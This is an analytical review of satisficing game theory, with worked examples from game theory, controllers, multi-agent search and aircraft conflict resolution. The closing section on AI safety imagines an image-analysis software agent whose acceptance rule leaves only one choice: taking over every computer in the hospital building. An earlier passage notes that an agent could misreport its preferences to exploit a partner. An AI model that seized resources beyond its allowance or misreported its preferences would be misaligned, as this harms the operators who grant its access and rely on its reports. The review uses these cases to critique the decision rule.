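Stirling and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which people who play once, without communicating, stonewall fairly often. They suggest that such people also care about the group. This is their reason for counting long prison sentences for the group as a cost.

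### Dissociation and vulnerability

The dissociation index α is the joint rejectability of both prisoners stonewalling. (It is unrelated to the α in praxeic utility.) A high α means that the prisoners tend to act separately, without regard for coordination. The vulnerability index β is the joint rejectability of both confessing. A high β means that each will risk a long sentence in the hope of a better result for both. Joint rejectability sums to 1 over the four combinations of choices, so α + β can be at most 1. The two combinations in which only one prisoner confesses split the remainder equally.

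Selectability depends on what the pair rejects. If the prisoners put all their rejectability on both confessing, they put all their selectability on both stonewalling. If they put it on any other combination, they select both confessing. Multiplying these all-or-nothing rules by the rejectabilities and adding up gives

pS(both stonewall) = β,

pS(both confess) = α + 2 · (1 − α − β)/2 = 1 − β.

At q = 1, the group's test becomes:

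| Combination | Joint selectability | Joint rejectability | Group accepts if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stonewall | β | α | β ≥ α |
| Both confess | 1 − β | β | β ≤ 1/2 |
| Only the first confesses | 0 | (1 − α − β)/2 | α + β = 1 |
| Only the second confesses | 0 | (1 − α − β)/2 | α + β = 1 |

Each prisoner's own scores come from the same table. Stonewalling has a selectability of β and a rejectability of α + (1 − α − β)/2 = (1 + α − β)/2. A prisoner therefore accepts stonewalling if

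β ≥ (1 + α − β)/2, which simplifies to β ≥ (1 + α)/3.

A similar calculation shows that a prisoner accepts confessing if β ≤ (1 + α)/3. The individual test for stonewalling is usually stricter than the group's because it includes the cost of being the only one to stonewall, an outcome with no selectability to offset that cost.

### Two settings

Each cell below gives selectability against rejectability at q = 1:

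| | α = 0.2, β = 0.45 | α = 0.1, β = 0.36 |
|---|---|---|
| Group: both stonewall | 0.45 against 0.20, accepts | 0.36 against 0.10, accepts |
| Group: both confess | 0.55 against 0.45, accepts | 0.64 against 0.36, accepts |
| Group: only one confesses | 0 against 0.175, rejects | 0 against 0.27, rejects |
| Individual: stonewall | 0.45 against 0.375, accepts | 0.36 against 0.37, rejects |
| Individual: confess | 0.55 against 0.625, rejects | 0.64 against 0.63, accepts |

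With the settings on the left, the group accepts two combinations, but each prisoner accepts only stonewalling, so both stonewall and serve 1 year. With the settings on the right, the group again accepts the combination in which both stonewall, and by a higher ratio (3.6 instead of 2.25). But each prisoner narrowly rejects stonewalling, so both confess and serve 5 years.

Negotiation would not keep the prisoners from both confessing, because that option already satisfies the group and each prisoner at q = 1, and a procedure that looks for any agreement stops there. If they had lowered q to 0.97, stonewalling would also have passed every test, and they could have chosen it with a suitable tie-breaker.

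In this game, the group always accepts the combination that the prisoners choose individually at q = 1. If each accepts stonewalling, then 3β ≥ 1 + α. Since α + β ≤ 1, this implies 3β ≥ 2α + β, or β ≥ α, which is the group's condition for both stonewalling. The same substitution shows that β ≤ 1/2 whenever each accepts confessing. The outcome therefore depends only on whether β is above or below (1 + α)/3.

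### Is cooperation explained or assumed?

The sentence lengths do not appear in these formulas. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.45, the prisoners stonewall and get 1 year each instead of 5. They would still stonewall if it saved them only a day, or if the penalty for stonewalling alone were life imprisonment. A designer who sets β high enough has assumed cooperation, so the calculation cannot explain it.

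The designer could base α and β on the prison sentences by using the group's own definition of cost, which is total time in jail. The prisoners serve 2 years between them if both stonewall and 10 years in each of the other three combinations, for a total of 32 years across all four. This gives α = 2/32 = 0.06 and β = 10/32 = 0.31. Since β is below (1 + α)/3 = 0.35, both prisoners confess. If the sentence for both confessing were 7 years each instead of 5, β would rise to 14/36 = 0.39 and they would stonewall. α and β can therefore depend on the sentences, but Stirling and colleagues leave them free to represent any disposition.

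The all-or-nothing rules also affect the result. Prisoners who reject the combinations in which only one confesses can avoid them equally well by both confessing or both stonewalling, but Stirling and colleagues call it obvious that they should both confess. If the designer instead splits the selectability equally between these two outcomes in such cases, and keeps the dispositions at α = 0.1 and β = 0.36, the selectability of both stonewalling rises from 0.36 to 0.36 + 0.27 = 0.63. Each prisoner then accepts only stonewalling and serves 1 year instead of 5.

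Maximizing agents can also cooperate if their payoffs include concern for others. Suppose each prisoner minimizes their own years plus w times the other's. If the other stonewalls, stonewalling gives a total of 1 + w and confessing gives 10w, so stonewalling is at least as good when w ≥ 1/9. The concern required depends on the sentences. If both stonewalling brought 4 years each, w would have to be at least 2/3. Both confessing also remains a Nash equilibrium as long as w is at most 1, so concern up to that level doesn't guarantee cooperation.

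*Hypergame Rationalisability* (2025) gives a more systematic version of this approach. It uses hypergames, in which each player may perceive the game differently, and searches for payoffs that fit particular social attitudes. The search found four payoff structures that make mutual cooperation a Nash equilibrium.

Players without concern for others can also cooperate under the original payoffs if they accept some shortfall from their best payoff. *Games With Tolerant Players* (2017) studies such players and relates their tolerance to satisficing. A prisoner who tolerates an extra year in jail can stonewall if the other does too. The length of the jail sentences again matters, because a 4-year sentence for both stonewalling would require a tolerance of 4 years.

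Stirling and colleagues answer that their agents can respond to one another's preferences, not just to one another's actions. They say that in a conventional game, attitudes such as cooperation become visible only when an analyst compares the players' utilities, and that adding a disposition to coordinate would change the payoff matrix and therefore the game.

The reply works for the hospital robots, since robot 2's preference changes when robot 1's does, but not for this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which neither prisoner's preference is conditional on the other's. Here α and β apply to the pair, and the rules connect the pair's costs to the pair's benefits. The objection about changing the game applies to the satisficing version too, because that version adds a concern for group jail time that the original matrix leaves out. The example shows how to program a disposition to cooperate,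 but it gives no reason to prefer satisficing agents to maximizers with the same disposition.

### When attitudes conflict

The two prisoners share α and β, so their attitudes cannot conflict, but agents with separate attitudes may do badly together. Suppose two players divide 10 coins in the Ultimatum game. A greedy proposer offers 2 coins and a fair one offers 5. A proud responder refuses an offer of 2, while a meek one accepts it. When a greedy proposer meets a proud responder, neither gets anything.

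Nokleby and Stirling (2007) warn in *Attitude Adaptation in Satisficing Games* that satisficing players with conflicting attitudes may behave dysfunctionally and perform poorly. To address this, they use evolutionary game theory, which studies how successful strategies spread through a population, to let players adapt their attitudes to their circumstances. They apply the method to the Ultimatum game.

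A common model of such adaptation is replicator dynamics. If a share x of the population has some attitude, that share changes at the rate

x · (f − f̄),

where f is the average payoff to players with that attitude and f̄ is the average for the whole population. Attitudes that earn more than average become more common.

If half of the responders in the 10-coin example are proud, greedy proposers average 0.5 × 8 = 4 coins and fair ones get 5, so greed starts to decline. If only a quarter are proud, greedy proposers average 6 coins and greed spreads. Proud responders earn less than meek ones as long as any proposers are greedy, so pride declines. Refusals can therefore disappear either because proposers become fair or because responders come to accept low offers.

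Nokleby and Stirling also extend the Nash equilibrium from actions to attitudes, and show that their method leads players towards this equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing its own attitude alone. A greedy proposer and a proud responder are not in equilibrium, because either could gain by changing its attitude. A greedy proposer and a meek responder are in equilibrium, and the proposer gets 8 coins while the responder gets 2. So an equilibrium in attitudes removes the dysfunction in this example but does not ensure a fair division.

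### The stag hunt

Nokleby and Stirling's other main test was the stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose between stag and hare. Suppose each gets 4 if they both hunt stag and 0 for hunting stag alone, while hunting hare yields 3 whatever the other does. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are Nash equilibria. Each hunter gets more when both hunt stag, but hunting hare is safer.

If a share x of a population always hunts stag and partners meet at random, stag hunters average 4x and hare hunters get 3. Stag hunting spreads only if x is above 3/4, so a few cooperators in a population of hare hunters soon disappear. *The Stag Hunt* (Nokleby and Stirling, 2006) argues that satisficing players' greater flexibility makes it possible for cooperation to emerge through replicator dynamics. *Attitude Adaptation in Satisficing Games* (Nokleby and Stirling, 2009), the later journal version of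 their work on attitudes, reports numerical results in which cooperation can emerge much more readily than in traditional evolutionary models.

A simplified case shows why conditional preferences could have this effect. Suppose some hunters can tell what their partner prefers, and hunt stag only with a partner who is also willing. They get 4 with one another and 3 with everyone else. If they make up a share x of the population, they average

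4x + 3(1 − x) = 3 + x,

which is more than a hare hunter's 3 however small x is. They no longer need to start as three quarters of the population.

This advantage depends on reading partners correctly. If a conditional hunter mistakes a hare hunter for a willing partner 10 percent of the time, its average payoff falls to 4x + 2.7(1 − x), and cooperation spreads only when x is above about 0.23. In *Satisficing Learning Dynamics in the Stag Hunt*, Nokleby, Stirling and Swindlehurst (2006) note that conditional utilities require accurate information about other players' preferences. They propose that players estimate these preferences through repeated interaction, and find that in most circumstances players learn enough to make correct decisions.

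Other changes to the model can also help agents cooperate in a stag hunt. *Individual and Cultural Learning in Stag Hunt* compares cultural learning with learning based on each agent's own beliefs about the others. Both have the same stable equilibria in the games it studies, but cultural learning reaches the efficient ones from a much wider range of starting points. Nokleby and Stirling's result would be stronger evidence for satisficing if their players also did better than conventional agents with the same information and similar ways of learning.

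The result does not carry over easily to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Hunting stag is already the best reply to a partner who hunts stag, so adaptation only has to bring the players to an existing equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best reply to stonewalling is to confess. *A very short intro to evolutionary game theory* therefore classes confession, but not hunting stag, as "unbeatable". If prisoners met at random and could not recognize one another's attitudes, adaptation by payoff would favour those who confess. Judging attitudes by payoff also reintroduces the sentence lengths that α and β left out.

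### An exploitative partner

A hare hunter gains nothing by pretending to be cooperative, because a hare is worth 3 whether or not the partner waits for a stag. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, a prisoner who persuades the other to stonewall and then confesses goes free.

The satisficing version of the game leaves out this danger because it gives both prisoners the same α and β and assigns zero selectability to combinations in which only one confesses. In practice, a designer may control only one of the agents. An accommodating agent with α = 0.2 and β = 0.45 stonewalls. If the other agent is purely self-interested, with α = 1 and β = 0, it confesses and the accommodating agent gets 10 years. The accommodating agent's scores don't reflect this risk because they don't include the other agent's actual disposition.

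Stirling and colleagues allow for uncertainty about the two numbers. An agent can average over their possible values or plan for the worst case. Suppose α is 0.2 and β could be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.52, with an average of 0.42. An agent that uses the average stonewalls, because 0.42 is above the threshold of 0.40. An agent that plans for the lowest value confesses. Planning for the worst case protects the agent from exploitation, but it also makes the agent confess when paired with many partners who would have stonewalled.

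If agents have to report their own preferences, conditional preferences give them another way to exploit one another. If robot 1 carries towels but reports the preferences it has when carrying a blood sample, robot 2 favours waiting. A robot owned by another company could report an urgent delivery every time and never wait. The guarantee against subjugation would not help robot 2, because the option "robot 1 waits, robot 2 goes" satisfies it even if robot 1 never waits.

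Archibald and colleagues think individual rationality suits competitive societies well, and they offer their alternative for mixed-motive ones, where agents have reasons both to compete and to coordinate. The Prisoner's Dilemma is a mixed-motive game, and so is the doorway example if the robots have different owners. Exploitation is therefore a problem in the situations they designed the method for.

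If the agents meet repeatedly, an accommodating agent can respond to what its partner does. Tit-for-tat stonewalls in the first round and then copies the other player's last action. Anatol Rapoport entered this rule in Robert Axelrod's tournament of repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, which it won, and Stirling and colleagues drew on its success when they chose their two dispositions. Over ten rounds against a partner that always confesses, tit-for-tat would receive 55 years, 10 in the first round and 5 in each of the other nine. An agent that always stonewalled would receive 100 years and one that always confessed would receive 50, so starting with trust adds only 5 years to tit-for-tat's sentence.

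Agents that learn from their own payoffs can also stop cooperating with an exploiter. In *Learning To Cooperate in a Social Dilemma*, Stimpson and Goodrich adapt a rule in which an agent keeps an action that meets its aspiration level, similar to the rule Crandall and Goodrich later used. Payoffs range from 1 for the worst result to 4 for the best. If the partner always confesses, the agent gets 1 for stonewalling and 2 for confessing. An aspiration level that starts above 1 stays above 1, because the agent averages it only with payoffs of 1 or 2. Stonewalling therefore never satisfies the agent, so the agent eventually settles on confessing.

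Both rules respond only after the partner has confessed, so a partner that stonewalls in nine minor rounds and confesses in a tenth with much higher stakes can still exploit either of them.

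## Results in control tasks and simulated air traffic

An automatic controller may choose an action a hundred times a second, and each choice affects the ones that follow. In a 1998 paper, Goodrich and colleagues used the method in three simulated controllers and compared two of them with optimal control. Members of Stirling's group also applied the method to drivers, search teams and aircraft.

### Scoring actions at every time step

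Designing an optimal controller normally requires a model of the system that holds for the whole task. Goodrich and colleagues used controllers that plan only one or two steps ahead. At each step the controller scores the available actions, carries out one, measures the system's new state and begins again. Engineers call this a receding horizon, because the end of the planning period keeps moving forward.

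Both scores come from the index that an engineer would otherwise minimize. An action's benefit depends on how close it brings the system to the goal by the end of the horizon, and its cost depends on what the system incurs on the way, such as fuel use.

Suppose a tank of water is 3 degrees too cold, and each kilowatt of heating raises the temperature by 1 degree before the next step. The controller squares the error that would remain after each setting and subtracts it from the largest squared error, 9, so that smaller errors get higher scores. It measures cost by the square of the power:

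| Power (kW) | Error left (degrees) | Benefit | Selectability | Cost | Rejectability | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 0.23 | 1 | 0.07 | +0.16 |
| 2 | 1 | 8 | 0.36 | 4 | 0.29 | +0.08 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 0.41 | 9 | 0.64 | −0.23 |
| Total | | 22 | 1.00 | 14 | 1.00 | |

At q = 1 the controller accepts every setting except 3 kW. Goodrich and colleagues' controllers choose the action with the largest difference, which here is 1 kW. The tank is then 2 degrees too cold, and the controller scores all four settings again.

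Most controllers choose from a continuous range of settings instead of four. Goodrich and colleagues prove that if the benefit curve bends downwards and the cost curve bends upwards, the accepted actions form a single interval. They also prove that each undominated action has the largest difference at some value of q. Changing q therefore moves the controller smoothly between the acceptable action with the lowest cost and the most effective one.

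### Comparisons with optimal control

The first task was to bring an unstable linear system to rest at low cost. Engineers can calculate the optimal controller for such a system exactly, which makes the task a useful benchmark. With a horizon of one step, the satisficing controller's total cost was about 4 percent above the optimum. This did not surprise Goodrich and colleagues, since other short-horizon controllers also do well on linear systems. Each decision took one matrix inversion, seven matrix multiplications and a few additions, which added little to the computing load.

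The second was Zermelo's problem, in which a ship has to reach an island as quickly as possible through strong currents. The controller sets only the ship's heading. A heading has a high benefit if it moves the ship quickly towards the island and a high cost if it makes the ship slow.

With a one-step horizon, the controller missed a faster route that crossed one of the axes through the island. With two steps, it crossed the axis and saved time, but was still about 17 percent worse than the optimum. At a high q, the ship overshot the island and turned back. A lower q prevented this, but lowering it further made the trip longer again because the ship no longer made full use of the currents. A designer therefore has to find a good q by trial, although Goodrich and colleagues say the results are not overly sensitive to it.

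The ship's two scores also overlap, because moving quickly towards the island both raises a heading's benefit and lowers its cost. Goodrich and colleagues split the index this way by adding a speed term to one part and subtracting it from the other. This leaves the total unchanged, but it does not meet their own requirement that a designer develop the two measures independently.

### Swinging up a pendulum

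The third task had no optimal solution for comparison. A pendulum hangs from a cart, and the controller can only push the cart sideways. The controller has to swing the pendulum up, balance it and return the cart to its starting point. Many controllers for this system use a linear approximation that is accurate only within about 10 degrees of upright, whereas Goodrich and colleagues started with the pendulum hanging straight down.

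A push changes the speeds of the cart and the pendulum at the next step, but their positions change only at the step after. If the controller scored each push by the positions one step ahead, all pushes would look equally good. Goodrich and colleagues therefore score each part of the system's state at the first step where the push can affect it. The same procedure works for any system of this kind, and it lets the controller keep a short horizon without ignoring delayed effects.

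In the simulation, the cart moved back and forth until the pendulum had enough momentum to reach the top. The controller then balanced the pendulum and slowly returned the cart to the origin. The same controller also succeeded when the pendulum's mass drifted at random during the run. Calculating an optimal solution in advance for that version would have required knowing every future value of the mass.

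The pendulum result is the most impressive of the three, because the controller solved a hard nonlinear problem with formulas simple enough to evaluate at every step. However, the evidence comes from individual runs, with no success rates over many starting positions. The outcome also depended on a cost score built for the task. The designers added terms linking the cart's position to the pendulum's angle, because a single force has to control both. These terms caused a sudden jolt each time the pendulum swung through its lowest point, and a real motor might not be able to deliver that force.

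### What the controllers maximize

All three controllers take the action with the largest difference, so they are maximizers, like the drone, which used the same rule.

Let T(u) be the cost of the error left at the end of the horizon and R(u) the cost incurred on the way. An action's benefit is A(u) = c − T(u), where c is a constant. The controller therefore looks for the action with the largest value of

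(c − T(u))/ΣA − q · R(u)/ΣR.

Multiplying by ΣA and dropping the constant c shows that the same action minimizes

T(u) + w · R(u), where w = q · ΣA/ΣR.

This is an ordinary control index with a weight w on running cost, except that the satisficing controller's weight changes from step to step. At the heater's first step, with q = 1, w is 22/14 = 1.57. At the second step the tank is 2 degrees too cold, the benefits are 0, 3, 4 and 3, and w falls to 10/14 = 0.71. Power now has less than half its former weight, although electricity is no cheaper, because the method calculates the weight from the options available at each step.

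The formula also explains a theorem in the 1998 paper. Goodrich and colleagues prove that if the horizon covers the whole task, the action with the largest difference is the optimal one. When q makes w equal to 1, the controller minimizes the engineer's own index. For the heater's first step, that q is 14/22 = 0.64. The theorem shows that the method is consistent with optimal control, but a controller with a horizon that long would have to solve the planning problem the method was meant to avoid.

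The losses of 4 and 17 percent therefore come from a short horizon and a shifting weight. The controllers would have acted the same way without the acceptance test, so the losses are not evidence about it. A better comparison would set each satisficing controller against an ordinary one with the same short horizon and a fixed weight, but the 1998 paper does not include this comparison.

### Deciding when to change what one is doing

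In *Satisficing Revisited*, Goodrich and colleagues instead use the acceptance test to decide when a person or machine should switch from one skill to another. A skill is a learned pattern of behaviour suited to certain conditions. A driver's skills, for example, include holding a steady speed on an open road, following the car ahead in traffic, and braking.

The agent continues with its current skill as long as that skill passes the test. When that skill fails, the agent switches to any skill that passes. If none passes, the agent has to lower q or learn something new.

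Goodrich and colleagues illustrate the rule with a driver who has followed a slow vehicle for a long time on a nearly empty road. Passing would be safe and would save time, so it dominates following. But following is still good enough, so the rule does not require the driver to consider anything else. A driver with attention to spare may notice the better option and take it. Goodrich and colleagues therefore call the acceptance test mandatory and the removal of dominated options discretionary.

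In the driving study, the acceptance test can save work because the agent checks one skill at each moment and examines the others only when that skill fails the test. The agent can score a skill without examining the others because each score comes from a fixed curve fitted to earlier data, not from a total over all the options.

Suppose another car cuts in, and the fitted curves give leaving cruise control on a benefit of 0.30 and a cost of 0.90. With a multiple of 0.20, the threshold is 0.18 and cruise control stays on. With a multiple of 0.53, the threshold is 0.48 and the rule calls for braking. These are the two multiples that Goodrich and colleagues tried on the simulator data:

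| Multiple | All errors | Braking predicted, driver did not brake | Driver braked, braking not predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 10.0% | 1.9% | 8.1% |
| 0.53 | 13.3% | 8.4% | 4.9% |

The lower multiple gives fewer errors overall but misses more of the cases where drivers braked. For a system that warns drivers, the higher multiple might be better, because a missed warning can be more dangerous than an unnecessary one. A designer would have to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed warning, which the total error rate doesn't show.

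This study tests the acceptance rule more directly than the controllers do, because its predictions come from comparing the two scores, with no further maximization. But Goodrich and colleagues did not use the rule to control the car, and they report no error rates for a simpler rule, such as braking whenever the time gap falls below a fixed length.

### A team that must stay in contact

In their 2008 paper on social utility, Archibald and colleagues gave several simulated agents the joint task of visiting every node of a graph by moving along the edges that connect the nodes. Each agent can communicate only within a fixed radius, and the team has to stay connected, if necessary by relaying messages from one agent to the next.

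An agent gives an unvisited node a weight of 5 and a visited one a weight of 1, then converts the weights into shares of selectability. If all the nodes within reach have had a visit, the agent favours moves that lead to an unvisited node in fewer steps. Rejectability depends on the distance to the nearest teammate. If d is that distance after a move, d₀ the present distance and D the communication radius, the cost before conversion to shares is

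2^m, where m is the largest of 1, d/d₀ and 2d/D.

The cost stays at 2 as long as the agent moves no further from its nearest teammate and remains within half the radius. The cost rises exponentially beyond either limit.

The group has separate scores. A combination of moves gets one point for each different node it reaches, plus another if that node is unvisited. Five agents that move to four unvisited nodes and one visited node score 5 + 4 = 9. The group's cost is 0 if the combination keeps the team connected and 1 if it doesn't.

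The group's acceptance test is therefore a simple constraint that accepts every combination keeping the team connected and rejects all others. The test works only because Archibald and colleagues do not convert the group's cost into shares. If ten combinations broke the connection, each would have a rejectability of 0.1 after conversion, so one with a selectability of 0.12 would pass.

The negotiation procedure links the two sets of scores. Suppose agent 2 is standing between agents 1 and 3 and relays their messages. It can move to an unvisited node, stay on its present node or move to another visited one. The unvisited node is 1.5 units from its nearest teammate, who is now 1 unit away, and the radius is 2 units. The other two moves leave that distance at 1 unit:

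| Move | Selectability | Cost | Rejectability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the unvisited node | 0.71 | 2.83 | 0.41 | 1.72 |
| Stay | 0.14 | 2.00 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Go to a visited node | 0.14 | 2.00 | 0.29 | 0.49 |

At q = 1, agent 2 accepts only the unvisited node. If going there would cut off agent 3, the group rejects every combination that includes this move. The agents then gradually lower q, and at about 0.49 agent 2 accepts staying where it is. Agents 1 and 3 can then keep searching while agent 2 relays their messages.

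Archibald and colleagues often saw this behaviour in their simulations and call it emergent because they had not programmed any agent to act as a relay. They had, however, programmed the team never to lose contact, which on a sparse graph often requires an agent to stay in the middle.

For the main experiment they generated ten random graphs of 100 nodes, with each node connected to its four nearest neighbours. The best possible search was too expensive to compute, so they used a baseline in which a single agent planned its whole tour in advance. The planning program spent 30 minutes of computing time on each possible starting node. The averages were:

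| Agents | Nodes visited per agent | Node efficiency | Distance per agent | Distance efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 56% | 17.3 | 50% |
| 3 | 52 | 71% | 21.5 | 67% |
| 1 | 121 | 92% | 46.3 | 94% |
| 1 (baseline) | 111 | 100% | 43.5 | 100% |

Efficiency is the baseline's total divided by the number of agents, expressed as a percentage of what each agent actually did. For five agents, the baseline's 111 visits come to about 22 each, which is 56 percent of the 40 visits each agent made. The five-agent team travelled farther in total than the single satisficing agent, but each member travelled only 37 percent as far, so the team would finish much sooner if all agents moved at the same speed.

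The single satisficing agent came within 7 percent of the baseline's distance without planning a tour. The acceptance test probably contributed little to this good result. An agent without teammates cannot lose contact, so all its moves should have the same rejectability. The move with the highest selectability then passes the test at any q up to 1, and the tie-breaker picks it. In effect, the agent heads for the nearest unvisited node, a common rule of thumb for search.

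The team results make it harder to tell how much each part of the method contributed. The baseline agent could start anywhere and did not have to stay in contact with anyone, so it was not doing the same task as the team. Archibald and colleagues could have compared the team with one that took the connected combination with the highest group score, without testing individual scores. If that second team had searched equally well, the individual tests and negotiation would have added nothing to performance. The experiment also provides little evidence about conditional preferences, because each agent's scores depend on positions and visited nodes, not on its teammates' preferences.

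### Aircraft that give way to one another

Conditional preferences are central to the group's work on air traffic. Ground controllers normally keep aircraft apart. Under "free flight", crews could change their own routes in real time, so the aircraft would have to resolve conflicts among themselves. In *A cooperative multi-agent approach to free flight*, Hill, Johnson and colleagues (2005) argue that central control is impractical between airports and that on-board decisions have to be cooperative. In *A satisficing approach to free flight*, Johnson, Hill and colleagues (2005) present the method as decision support for pilots with more autonomy.

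*A Satisficing Approach to Aircraft Conflict Resolution* (Stirling, Archibald and colleagues, 2008) gives the fullest account. The simulated aircraft fly at constant speed and can avoid one another only by changing heading. The main idea is "situational altruism": an aircraft gives way to another only if the other will use the concession.

Suppose aircraft A and B are on crossing courses. With situational altruism, B turns right if A favours flying straight on, but keeps its course if A has to turn left anyway to avoid a third aircraft. An aircraft that always gave way would turn in both cases, and in the second its detour would waste fuel without helping anyone.

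The 2008 paper on social utility shows how to write this down. B's conditional selectability is 1 for turning if A favours flying straight, and 1 for flying straight if A favours turning. B's own selectability for turning is therefore equal to A's selectability for flying straight. Let B's costs reflect only the extra distance, with a rejectability of 0.6 for turning and 0.4 for flying straight. At q = 1:

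| A's selectability for flying straight | B's selectability for turning | B's selectability for flying straight | B accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | Turning |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | Flying straight |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.45 | Flying straight |

In the first two rows B behaves as intended. The third row is dangerous because A mildly favours flying straight and B's concern about distance outweighs the concession. If A flies straight, the two aircraft stay on crossing courses. The designer can prevent this by including collision risk in B's costs. If that raises the rejectability of flying straight to 0.7 and lowers that of turning to 0.3, B turns in the third row as well. Safety therefore depends on the scores as well as on the rule for giving way.

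In this small example, the acceptance test puts the aircraft on the same course as a maximizer using the same scores. With two options and q = 1, the two differences sum to zero, so unless both are zero, the aircraft accepts only the option with the larger difference. The test could matter when each aircraft has several acceptable headings and the group has to find a combination that suits everyone. Stirling and colleagues emphasize this possibility, saying that the approach allows groups in which every decision maker receives due consideration.

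The paper's abstract reports simulations of a variety of scenarios and describes the resulting behaviour as attractive in both safety and performance, but it gives no figures for either. To judge the claim, a reader would need to know both how often aircraft came closer than the permitted distance and how much longer their flights became, since aircraft can easily stay apart by making very wide detours.

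Comparing the method with others on the same traffic would also be important and could separate the effects of its parts. One version could keep the conditional preferences but let each aircraft maximize the difference between its scores. Another could keep the acceptance test but make each aircraft's scores independent of what the others prefer. If the first version did as well as the full method and the second did worse, the conditional preferences would explain the method's performance. According to the abstract, the altruism comes from the way the aircraft form their preferences, not from the comparison of benefit with cost.

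### Italian traffic samples and unreliable messages

Researchers in Italy took up the idea under the name "Airborne Self-Separation". *Satisficing game theory for distributed conflict resolution and traffic optimisation* (Nanni, 2007) describes a program that simulates a satisficing algorithm in three dimensions. The algorithm is designed to resolve conflicts while improving overall traffic flow. The simulation uses air traffic samples from ENAV, Italy's air traffic services company.

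Recorded traffic is a harder test than an artificial pattern of crossing aircraft, because its routes and densities vary in ways a researcher might not think to include. However, the abstract gives no conflict rates or delays. It describes the results as a first step towards studying how such a technology would work in a realistic control environment.

Conditional preferences also make the aircraft dependent on communication, and an out-of-date message can be worse than none. If B's last information is that A will turn left, B keeps flying straight, even if A has since returned to its original course.

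With many aircraft, such failures could be frequent. If 20 aircraft each send their preferences to the other 19 at every step, they send 380 messages per step. If each message has a 99.9 percent chance of arriving, the chance that all of them arrive is 0.999³⁸⁰, or about 68 percent. In roughly one step out of three, at least one aircraft would have incomplete information. If two aircraft then calculated different lists of acceptable combinations, they could choose conflicting headings even if each followed the rules correctly.

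*Services for fault-tolerant conflict resolution in air traffic management* (Masci, Moniz and Tedeschi, 2008) addresses this weakness. It explores combining satisficing game theory with fault-tolerant protocols, which let computers coordinate even when some messages or machines fail. Such protocols could help all the aircraft work from the same information, but they would not correct badly chosen scores or stop an aircraft from reporting false preferences.

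Air traffic control and airlines already plan take-offs and landings together, a process called collaborative decision making. *Satisficing Game Approach to Collaborative Decision Making Including Airport Management* proposes a satisficing model that also gives the airport's management a part in these decisions. Like the aircraft studies, it makes a proposal for future air traffic management and does not report on a system in service.

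## Checking whether the rule is an alternative to maximizing

Goodrich and colleagues' controllers always took the action with the largest difference between benefit and weighted cost, so they were maximizers. A designer could keep the acceptance test but choose among the accepted options in some other way. Whether that would be an alternative to maximizing depends on whether the designer objects to maximizing as such, wants to prevent extreme actions, or wants to keep the agent from gathering resources and influence.

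The worries about extreme actions and influence come from research on AI safety. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) point out that an agent maximizing a badly specified goal can score highly in ways nobody intended, often by taking extreme or nonsensical actions.

### A threshold on one quantity

Stirling and Moon write J(u) for the difference pS(u) − q · pR(u). An option passes the acceptance test exactly when J(u) ≥ 0. The designer supplies two scores, but the test uses only J(u), which it compares with zero. This is Simon's rule with J as the payoff and zero as the aspiration level.

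Zero is less arbitrary than the house seller's $15,000, because it marks the point where benefit equals weighted cost. But the designer still chooses q and what counts towards each score, and those choices determine which options reach zero.

The accepted set has the highest total J of all possible sets, so it also solves a maximization problem, as the group admits in its note on praxeic utility. This is a weak objection to the method, because every threshold rule has the same property. Suppose the house seller could receive offers of $14,000, $16,000 and $25,000, and we value each set of offers by subtracting $15,000 from each offer and adding the results. The set of the two higher offers is worth $11,000, and adding the lowest reduces the total to $10,000. The set of acceptable offers therefore maximizes this total, even if the seller takes the $16,000 offer and never sees the $25,000 one.

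In another note, Stirling and colleagues conclude that optimization is a convenient way to reach a design that an engineer can defend as good enough. An engineer who designs an optimal regulator has to weight accuracy against the cost of control, and each ratio of weights gives a different "optimal" controller. The engineer adjusts the weights until the balance is acceptable.

In *Meliority*, the last chapter of his book, Stirling (2003) reports the criticism that Simon's aspiration levels condone deliberately accepting less than the ideal. Stirling's test avoids this criticism as long as q stays fixed, because its ideal is that benefit should cover cost. The criticism is harder to avoid in negotiation, where agents lower q until they agree. Stirling and Moon describe the result as satisficing by "a reduced level of what it means to be good enough".

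The test still differs from ordinary maximizing in some ways. It returns a set of options, so a person, a group of agents or a separate safety check can make the final choice. The test doesn't have to rank the options, but neither does a maximizer, which can go through the drone's five routes and remember the best one so far. The test saves work by stopping before it has checked every route, and it can only do that if the exchange rate is fixed in advance.

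Keeping the two scores separate also preserves information that J loses. At q = 1, J is 0.10 for route B, 0.06 for C and 0.02 for E, so B ranks ahead of both C and E. From these values alone, the program can't tell that E is behind B at every positive q, while C overtakes B when q is above 1.25. It needs both scores to find that B dominates E but not C.

### When only the extreme option passes

Stirling and Moon proved that if any option passes the test, the option that a maximizer of J would choose also passes.

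It can exclude all the moderate alternatives, though. Suppose a software agent analyses medical images for a hospital overnight. On either of two idle servers it would do work worth €10 and use €10 of electricity. If it took over every computer in the building, it would do work worth €1,000 and use €100 of electricity:

| Option | Benefit (€) | Cost (€) | Selectability | Rejectability | J at q = 1 |
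|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.08 | −0.07 |
| Server 2 | 10 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.08 | −0.07 |
| Whole building | 1,000 | 100 | 0.98 | 0.83 | +0.15 |

The agent accepts only the takeover. It rejects both servers, even though each covers its cost and using it is therefore intrinsically rational by the group's own definition. The servers fail because the takeover raises the average benefit per euro of cost to 1,020/120 = 8.5, while each server offers only 1. Both would pass if the takeover were not on the list.

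This is a bad property for a capable agent, because its ordinary plans become less acceptable as it gets better at discovering efficient but drastic plans. A Simon-style agent with an aspiration level of €10 could start on server 1 and stop looking.

The test also ignores scale. If an option passes at q = 1, it still passes when its benefit and cost both grow a thousandfold, because the average moves towards the option's ratio without exceeding it. The test does reject drastic plans that are inefficient. If the takeover used €2,000 of electricity, its ratio would be 0.5, just below the new average of 0.505, and only the servers would pass.

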